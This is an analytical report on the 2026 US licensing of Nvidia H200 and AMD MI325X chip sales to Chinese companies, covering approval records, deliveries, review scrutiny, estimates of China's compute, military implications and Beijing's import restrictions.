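By May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies under the H200 policy. Nvidia had probably delivered only a small part of its share when it stopped shipping in November. The approval figure comes from BIS licensing records that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November. The Export Control Reform Act normally keeps licence applications confidential, and the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes the release as the most detailed in the law's history.

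Members of Congress had been asking for such figures for almost a year. The same law requires the Commerce Department to give licensing information to the chairman or senior minority member of the relevant committees. Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats, invoked that law two weeks after Trump announced the H200 sales, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025). They also wanted a briefing before BIS approved any licence. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Coons was still asking Lutnick in May 2026 how many H200s the department had licensed and how many had gone to China. In July, Kessler told the House committee that his department had supplied a confidential list.

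According to an AP story in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), Mast published the records shortly after Huang stepped down amid allegations of an affair with an executive at Megaspeed. The US government is investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

### What BIS approved

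The released figures come from a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026, which covers applications since December 2025. Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), so BIS had approved 25.5% of them. The approvals spanned 21 applications and two products, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists four AMD approvals of 75,000 chips each, or 300,000 in all. Subtracting those from the total leaves 579,868 H200s, about two-thirds of the approved chips. That agrees with a Washington Post report, quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), that the department had approved "almost 580,000" Nvidia chips.

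| Buyer, including subsidiaries | H200 | MI325X | Total | Named by the committee as on the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 | No |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 75,000 | Yes |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 | 75,000 | No |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | 75,000 | No |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 43,000 | Yes |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | 4,000 | Yes |
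| Other buyers (remainder) | 307,868 | – | 307,868 | No |
| Total | 579,868 | 300,000 | 879,868 | |

The online retailer JD.com is probably among the other buyers. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* named it in May as one of roughly ten companies allowed to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. At that limit, the remaining 307,868 chips would require at least five more buyers, or ten including the five H200 buyers in the table.

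The 75,000 figure looks like a standard ceiling, since BIS allowed DiDi, a ride-hailing company, to buy as many chips as Alibaba, which runs one of China's largest clouds. The ceiling also seems to have applied to each supplier separately, because Tencent and ByteDance could each buy 75,000 chips from Nvidia and another 75,000 from AMD through subsidiaries. Those two groups account for just over a third of all the chips BIS approved.

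The ceiling was far below what Nvidia wanted to sell to the largest buyers. On 19 December 2025, almost four weeks before the new review policy took effect, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. BIS approved 75,000, about a sixth of that.

The May total is also out of date. In July the government cleared a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE to buy H200s (Ferreira, 2026, *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*). Two other Chinese companies got approval to buy advanced Nvidia or AMD chips around the same time. The total approved by November is therefore higher than 879,868, by an unknown amount.

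### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

Four of the approved buyers are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Their share is:

150,000 + 75,000 + 43,000 + 4,000 = 272,000 chips

272,000 ÷ 879,868 ≈ 31%

The share is higher for the H200 (34%) than for the MI325X (25%). Chris McGuire, a former US official who works on technology competition with China, called it "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. He described the chips as "shipped" to these companies in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne as *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), but the 31% is a share of approvals, and BIS marked the licences "Approved, not shipped". Listed companies' share of actual deliveries could be higher or lower.

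The Pentagon added some of the companies to its list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Bloomberg Law reporting cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Reviewers couldn't have checked for those later listings, so 31% overstates how much BIS approved for companies the Pentagon had already named. The timing is a weaker defence of the policy as a whole, because the Pentagon presumably had concerns about these companies before it listed them and could have raised them during the licence review.

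BIS's rule also applies a different test from the Pentagon's list. The exporter has to certify that the chips are not for military use, and a company with military ties can meet that requirement on paper if it plans to put them in a commercial cloud. The January 2026 policy therefore depends on a distinction between military and civilian use that BIS itself rejected when it wrote the 2022 rule. Critics who think the Chinese state can draw on any civilian company's computing power will find that distinction worthless.

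### From approval to delivery

Nvidia disclosed its first H200 licence on 25 February 2026. The licence covered a small number of chips, and Nvidia left data-centre sales in China out of its next forecast because it didn't know whether Beijing would let the chips in, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). In April, Lutnick testified that no H200s had gone to China. By mid-May, the ten or so companies with permission to buy them had still received none.

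The first shipments came by the summer. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports", and described the number as "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. A month later the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200s, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). Reuters, citing people familiar with the matter, has since reported deliveries of about 10,000 to each of several large Chinese internet companies. For Tencent, that is 13% of the H200s BIS had approved by May.

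Nvidia's accounts show that it earned $2.4 billion in China from the H200 and related chips in the quarter to October 2026, about 40 times what it made from the H20 under all of its August 2025 licences. At an assumed price of $20,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 120,000 H200s, or between 14% and 21% of the number approved by May. That is more than the total of 50,000 if five companies had received 10,000 each.

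These estimates may be closer than they look. More companies may have received chips than Reuters' sources mentioned, or Nvidia's average price may have been higher, particularly if the revenue includes other equipment sold with the chips. Some chips may also have been sold without reaching the mainland. The Next Web reported that H200s were piling up in Hong Kong in November while Beijing held back import approvals. In August, James (2026) had written in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. He put that allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, more than the 75,000 H200s in the May records, so either BIS had approved more by then or the figure was imprecise.

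A reasonable estimate is therefore that Nvidia sold around 100,000 H200s to Chinese customers and that the number running in mainland data centres is lower, perhaps by half. Both numbers could be off by tens of thousands. There is even less information about AMD, which responded to the committee's release by saying that it complies with US export law but did not say how many MI325X chips it had shipped.

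The 25% duty on $2.4 billion of H200 sales would come to $600 million if the chips' declared import value matched their sale price. The government had earlier collected nothing from the H20.

Licensed Hopper chips still made up less than 25% of Nvidia's revenue from customers in China and Hong Kong that quarter. Those customers accounted for roughly $11 billion, or about 9.5%, of the company's $115.8 billion total revenue.

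On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia was no longer selling licensed Hopper chips to China. Three days later a spokesperson said shipments had ended despite the approvals the company held. Most of the H200s BIS had licensed were never delivered, so US licensing did not limit the trade for most of 2026. Patrick Moorhead of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy told CNBC that sales were small because Beijing had not authorised the imports.

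### How carefully did officials check the applications?

Kessler has pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Two of them said he had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to a summary of the report in Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

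An override isn't improper in itself, because the other departments can escalate the dispute. It would be more troubling if officials had discouraged them from escalating. The report, published in November, describes pressure "in recent months", so much of that pressure may have concerned licences granted after the May records.

The accusation is unusual because companies had mostly complained that Kessler's bureau was too slow. A July letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), put the average processing time at 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and said American companies had lost business while they waited. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported that Kessler had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, whereas earlier under secretaries rarely got involved in individual cases. Lutnick often demanded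 the final say too.

The two complaints could both be true, since an official with a say over every licence can delay routine applications and still hurry a few that the president wants approved. But there is little sign that the first H200 licence was rushed. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow the sales, and Nvidia disclosed the licence 79 days later. If Nvidia applied soon after the announcement, the review may well have taken about as long as the 2025 average.

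Mast objected mainly to some of the companies involved. Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that he called "fake companies" and suspected were smuggling fronts. The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and connections to companies under national security sanctions. A third firm, Aivres Systems, also appeared on several applications, and the committee said public reports had raised questions about whether all three might divert chips.

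What BIS did about them is less clear. Mast said that if BIS had approved sales to these firms, it was "of tremendous concern", which leaves open whether it had. The committee's release describes them as possible fronts that Nvidia wanted to use to "facilitate" sales to Chinese companies, so they may have been intermediaries rather than the final buyers. Their involvement would still be serious, since an intermediary that handles the chips could divert them. Nvidia should have had to explain the firms' role, and officials could have made removing them a condition of approval.

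According to the committee, every Nvidia and AMD application was rated "low" for diversion risk. If the companies rated their own applications, the ratings reflect the sellers' judgment more than the reviewers'. Either way, the ratings did not help distinguish Alibaba's order from one involving a firm with an empty office. The uniform ratings are the strongest evidence in the records for Meeks's complaint that BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny".

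The Commerce Department replied that the January rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants, and that several agencies take part in each decision. Neither point rebuts the specific charges. The requirements matter only if officials check that applicants have met them, and officials can consult other departments and still overrule them. BIS also pointed to its "long track record of transparency with Congress", including on applications it had rejected. The committee did get the records from the department, which partly supports that claim, but the public saw them only because Mast released them.

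Nvidia said that its "limited shipments" had been legal and authorised, and that the review had "spanned more than half a year", with strict conditions and limited volumes. Its description of the shipments fits the evidence, but the timescale is harder to reconcile with the May records, because BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of H200s within five months of Nvidia's December application for Tencent. Nvidia may also have been counting the later approvals.

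Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, told CNBC that officials did not seem to be approving everything "willy nilly". "It sounds like they approved about one out of every four," he said. He called the H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market.

Rasgon is right that BIS held back most of the chips companies requested, about 2.56 million, but the critics are worried about who the buyers are. According to the AP story, the companies requested all 3.4 million chips in the same 21 applications under which BIS approved 879,868. If so, BIS reduced the quantities without refusing any of those applications outright, which would explain why so many approvals were for exactly 75,000 chips. A cap on quantity limits how much computing power any one customer can get, but BIS would still need to check who the customer is. Some of the unapproved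 chips may also have been awaiting a decision in May, and sellers who expect a cut have a reason to request more than they need.

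## How much would H200-class chips add to China's AI capability?

Opponents of the H200 sales argue that China's AI industry lacks only computing power. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, writes that China at least matches the United States in data, researchers, algorithms, applications and electricity, and trails only in AI hardware. If that is right, it hardly matters that American buyers now prefer newer chips, because Chinese buyers can't get anything as good as the H200 in quantity. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues instead that selling Hopper chips such as the H200 would not give up the American lead, because Nvidia's best chips are now a generation ahead.

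The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the gain in China's AI capability would depend most on whether the United States sold China a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. The published estimates support this.

### What 500,000 H200s are worth

By arithmetic speed (TPP), one H200 equals almost seven H20s:

15,832 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 6.7

500,000 × 6.7 ≈ 3.3 million H20s

That is more than twice the number of H20s China ever bought, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts at about 1.5 million. But the ratio applies only to work limited by arithmetic speed, mostly training. The two chips are much closer on other measures.

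| | H20 | H200 | Number of H20s that match 500,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 3.3 million |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 96 | 141 | about 730,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 4,800 | 600,000 |
| NVLink speed (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 500,000 |

A company that mainly uses models to generate long answers for users would therefore gain little from replacing H20s with H200s, but a laboratory training a large model would gain a great deal. The laboratory would also spend less on networking, because it would need only about a seventh as many chips to do the same arithmetic.

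The H200 needs more power than newer chips to do the same work, but this matters less in China than elsewhere. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), so 500,000 chips would need about 640 megawatts before cooling. A server with Nvidia's newer B300 does 2.25 times as much 8-bit arithmetic for about 1.5 times the power. But China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2024, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a power buildout that could help China narrow the gap with the United States.

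Software makes the H200 more valuable compared with Chinese chips than its TPP suggests. McGuire reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80% of the H200's TPP on paper, but that DeepSeek's researchers measured its performance at 60% of the H100's, which has the same processor as the H200. Comparing them by TPP alone would overrate the Huawei chip by about a third.

### Four forecasts

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours strict controls, published its study the day before Trump announced the H200 sales. It first asked how much more a Chinese laboratory would pay to match an American training cluster built from B300s. In a typical cluster, servers account for 71% of the cost, networking for 19% and energy for 10%. Matching each B300 server takes 2.25 H200 servers, which together cost 23% more, need 2.25 times the networking and use 52% more energy:

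0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 ≈ 1.45

The study rounds this to a premium of about 50%, since networking costs also jump as a cluster grows. More than half of the premium comes from networking. A well-funded company could afford it, and the institute expected the Chinese state to pay part of it.

Nvidia had advertised its newest Blackwell systems as 30 times faster than the H200 at running models. The institute divided that by 2 because developers were not yet using Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic at scale, by 3.5 for networking and by 2.5 for the H200's lower price, which left an advantage of only 1.7 times. The networking adjustment is the shakiest of the three because it assumes that Chinese engineers could link H200s in larger groups than the eight that Nvidia's current products allow. If they could not, the institute estimated that Blackwell's advantage would be up to 5 times for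 large models that must answer quickly.

The study then estimated how much computing power each country would gain from chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unlimited H200 sales, that advantage would fall to 1.3 to 4.0 times if everyone trained with 8-bit numbers, or 2.1 to 6.7 times if American developers made full use of 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips such as the H200 don't support. Where the advantage fell within these last two ranges would depend largely on how many chips China bought. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the sales, because the export scenarios also include smuggled Blackwell chips and the no-export scenario does not.

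McGuire, writing just after the announcement, assumed that Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026. He compared this with a high forecast of Huawei's output and concluded that China would gain more computing power that year than it could otherwise produce annually until 2028 or 2029. If four companies split the chips equally and each put its share in a single data centre, each centre would be almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating, xAI's Colossus in Memphis.

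The January 2026 rule then capped exports at half of American sales. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them to American customers:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

Adding AMD's MI325X brings the cap to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. CNAS, a Washington think tank, put China's own production in 2026 at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s, the average of two outside estimates that were far apart. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated a similar cap but lower Chinese production.

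| Forecast | H200-class chips sold to China | China's own output in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, December 2025 | No limit | 1–2% of US output | US lead in new computing power falls from 21–49 times to 6.7–1.3 times |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 3 million | 2 million Huawei chips, weaker than the H200 | More than China could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 |
| CNAS, January 2026 | About 890,000 | Equal to 390,000 H200s | More than twice China's own output |
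| Institute for Progress, March 2026 | 817,000 to 1 million | Equal to about 250,000 H200s (implied) | About four times China's own output |

CNAS and the Institute for Progress use nearly the same figure for the cap, so the difference between "twice" and "four times" comes mostly from their estimates of Chinese production. McGuire estimated higher Huawei production than either of them, but his result is large because he assumed more than three times as many H200s as the rule ended up allowing.

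None of the four assumed anything close to what happened. The critics were right that the licences were large by Chinese standards. Using the two lower production estimates, the roughly 580,000 H200s that BIS had approved by May would have added 1.5 to 2.3 times China's own 2026 output. But Nvidia probably sold only about 100,000, or between a quarter and two-fifths of that output.

The delay also made the chips less useful, because any H200s that arrive in 2027 will compete with Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still consisted mostly of Hopper chips. The Institute for Progress expected developers to use Hopper chips for frontier training throughout 2026, since chips typically stay in use at the frontier for four years. Tang and Tran (2026) likewise said in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the sales would help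 Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term.

### How much computing power does China already have?

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5% to 14%, largely because they count different things. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. It left out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, included all three and estimated about 14%. Its unit, the "H100-equivalent", also works for H200s because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed.

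| Source of computing power | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The two sources mostly agree where they overlap. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei chips add up to about 1.16 million, or 6% of the 20 million that Epoch estimates for the world. The Atlantic Council also puts China's share at 14%, and the United States' at 74%, but for mid-2025. Those shares closely match Epoch's separate data on AI supercomputers, so the agreement with ChinaTalk's total may be a coincidence.

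A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also reached 2.8 million. Its author said this method involved much more guesswork and warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The figure for smuggled chips is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000, almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's figure.

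If 2.8 million is about right, 500,000 H200s would increase the computing power available to Chinese companies by 18%, or by 28% counting only chips inside China. The 100,000 Nvidia probably sold would add about 4%. Epoch estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone has the equivalent of about five million H100s. Huawei's data-centre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

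The effect on one company can be much larger than the effect on the national total, though. DeepSeek trained V3 with 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which do 8-bit arithmetic as fast as H200s. A buyer that received its full allowance of 75,000 H200s could in principle do the same work in about 37 hours. In practice it would take longer, because chips lose efficiency when so many share one job. Still, a company with that many chips could try to train far larger models or run dozens of experiments at V3's scale.

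### Do chips hold Chinese laboratories back?

The chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as the Institute for Progress quotes him. McGuire notes that DeepSeek still called computing power its biggest constraint in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model.

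Chinese state media have made similar admissions. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a July 2025 interview in the *People's Daily* acknowledged that the Nvidia chip available to China could not meet the training needs of models with a trillion parameters. The *People's Daily* is the Communist Party's own newspaper and gains nothing obvious from publicizing a weakness that American controls were designed to create, whereas a laboratory that trails its rivals has reasons to blame its equipment.

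Limited money may also restrict how much computing power Chinese companies can add. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the shortage of computing power to both export controls and limited capital, particularly at startups. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. McGuire thinks the controls cause the low spending, because Chinese cloud companies have few good chips to buy.

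H200 orders support McGuire's view, at least for the largest companies. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million by January 2026, at about $27,000 each. That comes to about $54 billion, slightly more than Alibaba's three-year spending plan. Buyers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need, so real demand was probably lower, but it was still far above what BIS approved. Chan's point about startups still holds, since they don't have Alibaba's or Tencent's money.

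In April, Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind the best American ones, which led in mathematics, coding and long tasks that models carry out on their own. By late November the gap looked more likely to grow than to close. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the lag could be as long as nine months. He attributed it to export controls, China's still-maturing chips and software, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Because the lag has several causes, it doesn't directly measure the effect of the chip controls.

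China's lag in AI capability is also smaller than the hardware gap would suggest. McGuire estimates that the computing power used for a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The Atlantic Council's figures give China roughly a fifth of US computing power, which on that trend would put it about 13 months behind if computing power were all that mattered. Chinese laboratories have presumably made up some of the difference through efficient engineering, such as DeepSeek's work on the H800, and through distillation.

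The same trend gives a rough idea of how much different quantities of H200s would matter. For each quantity, the last column below shows how long frontier training runs take to grow by the same proportion as China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents would if those chips were added.

| H200s added | Increase in China's computing power | Equivalent time on the frontier trend |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (probable sales) | 4% | about 9 days |
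| 580,000 (approved by May 2026) | 21% | about 7 weeks |
| 890,000 (CNAS's estimate of the cap) | 32% | about 10 weeks |
| 3 million (McGuire's assumption) | 107% | about 6 months |

This conversion is crude because it spreads the chips evenly over everything Chinese companies do with computing power. A government or company that concentrated them on one training project would gain more. Even so, three million H200s could plausibly have closed much of a nine-month gap, while Nvidia sold too few to do that.

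### Military use

BIS gave mostly military reasons for the first chip rule in 2022, but the evidence that H200-class chips would help China's armed forces is largely indirect. CNAS cites a CSET dataset on companies and institutions that had won more than one AI-related contract from the People's Liberation Army. Nearly three-quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. CNAS also says Chinese law requires commercial companies to assist the military and security services. It doubts that a company such as Alibaba would screen out customers against the Communist Party's wishes.

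This is good evidence that the military buys AI from ordinary companies. It doesn't show which chips those companies used, or whether the contracts needed anything like an H200. The licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released have a similar limit, since even a delivery to Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's list, would not prove military work.

Nvidia replies that China's military does not need its chips, which is plausible if it means the military does not need to buy them directly. Chinese companies have supplied chips equivalent to about 900,000 H100s, and the military could presumably get a share of them before any internet company. It also has good reason to avoid hardware that the US government can cut off. The Institute for Progress, which opposes the sales, notes that China already restricts the use of American AI chips in critical infrastructure.

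But the military could benefit without owning any H200s. It could buy a model that a civilian company had trained on them, much as the Pentagon has contracts totalling $800 million with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Or H200s in commercial data centres could free Chinese-made chips for military use. Nvidia's reply doesn't address either possibility. Neither would leave a record of American chips in military hands, so a lack of such records is weak evidence about how often either happens.

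Critics therefore mostly infer a military benefit from how China's economy works. This inference is reasonable, but it applies to almost any computing power that Chinese companies obtain, including from Huawei. It also gives no way to estimate how large the benefit is, though H200 sales are unlikely to have contributed much while they added only about 4% to China's total computing power.

### The cost to American buyers

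Selling H200s to China could also leave American companies with fewer chips. The January rule forbids this, but BIS did not explain how to check for it. In a March 2026 study, the Institute for Progress proposed a method that treats chips in stock separately from chips Nvidia still has to make.

The institute found only weak evidence of harm from selling existing stock. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and combined recorded sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But cloud companies were renting out all the H200s they had, and the typical rental price rose during 2025 from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour. Some American buyers might also have wanted the chips at the Chinese price of $27,000, since online sellers in the United States were asking $30,000 to $34,000. Large customers negotiate private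 discounts, so the question can't be settled without Nvidia's confidential records.

The evidence is much stronger for new production. The H200 needs high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and processor wafers, and suppliers of all three were short of capacity in 2026. The H200 and the B200 even use the same type of memory stack, six in an H200 and eight in a B200. If suppliers can't make any more stacks, the trade-off is:

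100,000 H200s × 6 stacks = 600,000 stacks

600,000 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s

A B200 does about 2.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H200, so the United States would lose 0.75 × 2.3 ≈ 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. The institute presents this as the maximum loss. American buyers would lose less if suppliers could expand production or if something other than memory were the bottleneck.

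The study also bears on Thomas Howell's argument that H200s don't displace Rubin chips because the two use different processes, packaging and memory. The finished parts differ, but TSMC's 4- and 3-nanometre processes share 85–90% of their tools, and two of the three big memory makers use the same production process for the memory dies in both chips. In early March 2026 Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, and moved the capacity to Rubin. If that report is accurate, H200 production competes with Rubin production, at least over a period of months.

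Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by then. At the institute's maximum rate, making them deprived American buyers of up to 187,500 B200s. That is less than 3% of the 6.89 million B300-equivalents that the institute expected the United States to produce in 2026, a forecast Feith cites. Nvidia could have filled all its probable sales to China from existing stock, so any loss to American buyers came mainly from H200s that it had built for Chinese orders but not delivered when it stopped selling in November.

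## Do sales of older chips slow China's own chip industry?

The main argument for selling older chips is that a Chinese company that buys from Nvidia doesn't buy from Huawei. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, defended this view in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Officials have made similar arguments. In BIS's January 2026 announcement, Kessler said that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

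### The case for selling

Nvidia's chips run programs written for CUDA, its programming platform. A laboratory that has spent years tuning its code for CUDA would have to rewrite much of it to use Huawei's chips at full speed, so it will usually prefer to buy from Nvidia again. *Jensen Huang Makes the Case for Selling Chips to China* (2026), a set of notes on part of the interview, reports Huang's broader argument that as Chinese models spread around the world, the ones built on American technology bring more users to American chips. He said that if DeepSeek's next model came out on Huawei first, it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation", and he cited the collapse of US telecoms exports after Huawei's rise as a warning. If he is right, Chinese developers will keep writing for Nvidia's chips until they can no longer buy them, and then move to Huawei's.

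Sacks and Huang also say that Nvidia's sales to China deprive Huawei of revenue and of the experience of serving demanding customers. If they are right, Huawei should sell less when Nvidia is allowed to sell more.

The remaining claim is that Chinese revenue helps pay for American research and jobs. Trump said the H200 policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing", as quoted by ArentFox Schiff. If that is right, losing the Chinese market should visibly damage Nvidia's business.

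All of these claims assume that the Chinese government will let its companies buy the chips.

### How Beijing responded

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced the return of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. It cited American lawmakers' proposals to put location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In August officials discouraged Chinese companies from ordering H20s, and the Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had offended senior leaders. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

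China resisted the H200 too. By the time BIS eased its policy in January 2026, Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the chip and outfoxing American strategy (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Yet he had earlier defended H20 sales as a way to take business from Huawei. According to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), Beijing had restricted purchases as part of its drive for self-sufficiency.

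In July, Beijing began to relent, and officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why a Chinese chip would not meet its needs. The total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). That would be about a third of the H200s that BIS had approved by May. Analysts told Feng that this was probably a "middle-ground solution", meant to relieve a temporary shortage of training chips while Chinese manufacturers caught up.

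The first sizeable deliveries followed in August. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, must approve each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

### Why the chips went to Hong Kong

Beijing, not Washington, wanted most of each buyer's H200s kept outside the mainland. It aimed to support Chinese chipmakers, according to a Reuters summary of Financial Times reporting, published in Deccan Chronicle as *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong.

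American policy pushes in nearly the opposite direction, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule makes licences harder to get for Chinese-owned sites abroad than for those in China. The bureau restated the licence requirement for sites abroad in guidance on 31 May 2026. China's commerce ministry called the guidance an abuse of export controls, although lawyers saw it as more of a clarification than a new restriction, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026). Beijing was protesting against American limits on Chinese purchases abroad while also limiting purchases at home.

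Hong Kong satisfies both governments because it has its own customs system but, as Morrison Foerster explains, counts as part of China under US export controls.

| Where a Chinese company puts its H200s | US licence policy | Beijing's position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Case-by-case review | Small quantities only |
| Hong Kong | Case-by-case review | Allowed |
| Malaysia | Presumption of denial | Outside the mainland, as Beijing prefers |

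Macau would also fit both policies in principle, but the reports mention only Hong Kong, where companies would struggle to install many chips. Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mostly reserved for Chinese customers, but Hong Kong is short of data centres and there are worries about its power supply, according to now財經's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*.

Hong Kong's shortage of data center capacity may be what protects Huawei. ByteDance can use a chip in Hong Kong over a network almost as easily as one in Shanghai, so moving an H200 across the border does little by itself to create demand for Chinese chips. The effect is much larger when most H200s are sent to Hong Kong and the city can't house them.

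### What Chinese manufacturers can supply

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main alternative to Nvidia's. Huawei's September 2025 roadmap gives enough detail to calculate their TPP.

| Chip | Date in the 2025 roadmap | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Early 2025 | about 12,800 | 128 | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | about 8,000 | 128 | 1,600 |
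| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | about 8,000 | 144 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | about 16,000 | 288 | 9,600 |
| Nvidia H200 | On sale since 2024 | 15,832 | 141 | 4,800 |

The 950 chips score lower than the 910C, although they add newer low-precision number formats that suit AI work. On this plan, Huawei would not match the H200's arithmetic speed until the 960, about three years after the H200 went on sale. The 960 would have twice the H200's memory and bandwidth. Huawei's figures are its own peak ratings, and DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed well below its rating.

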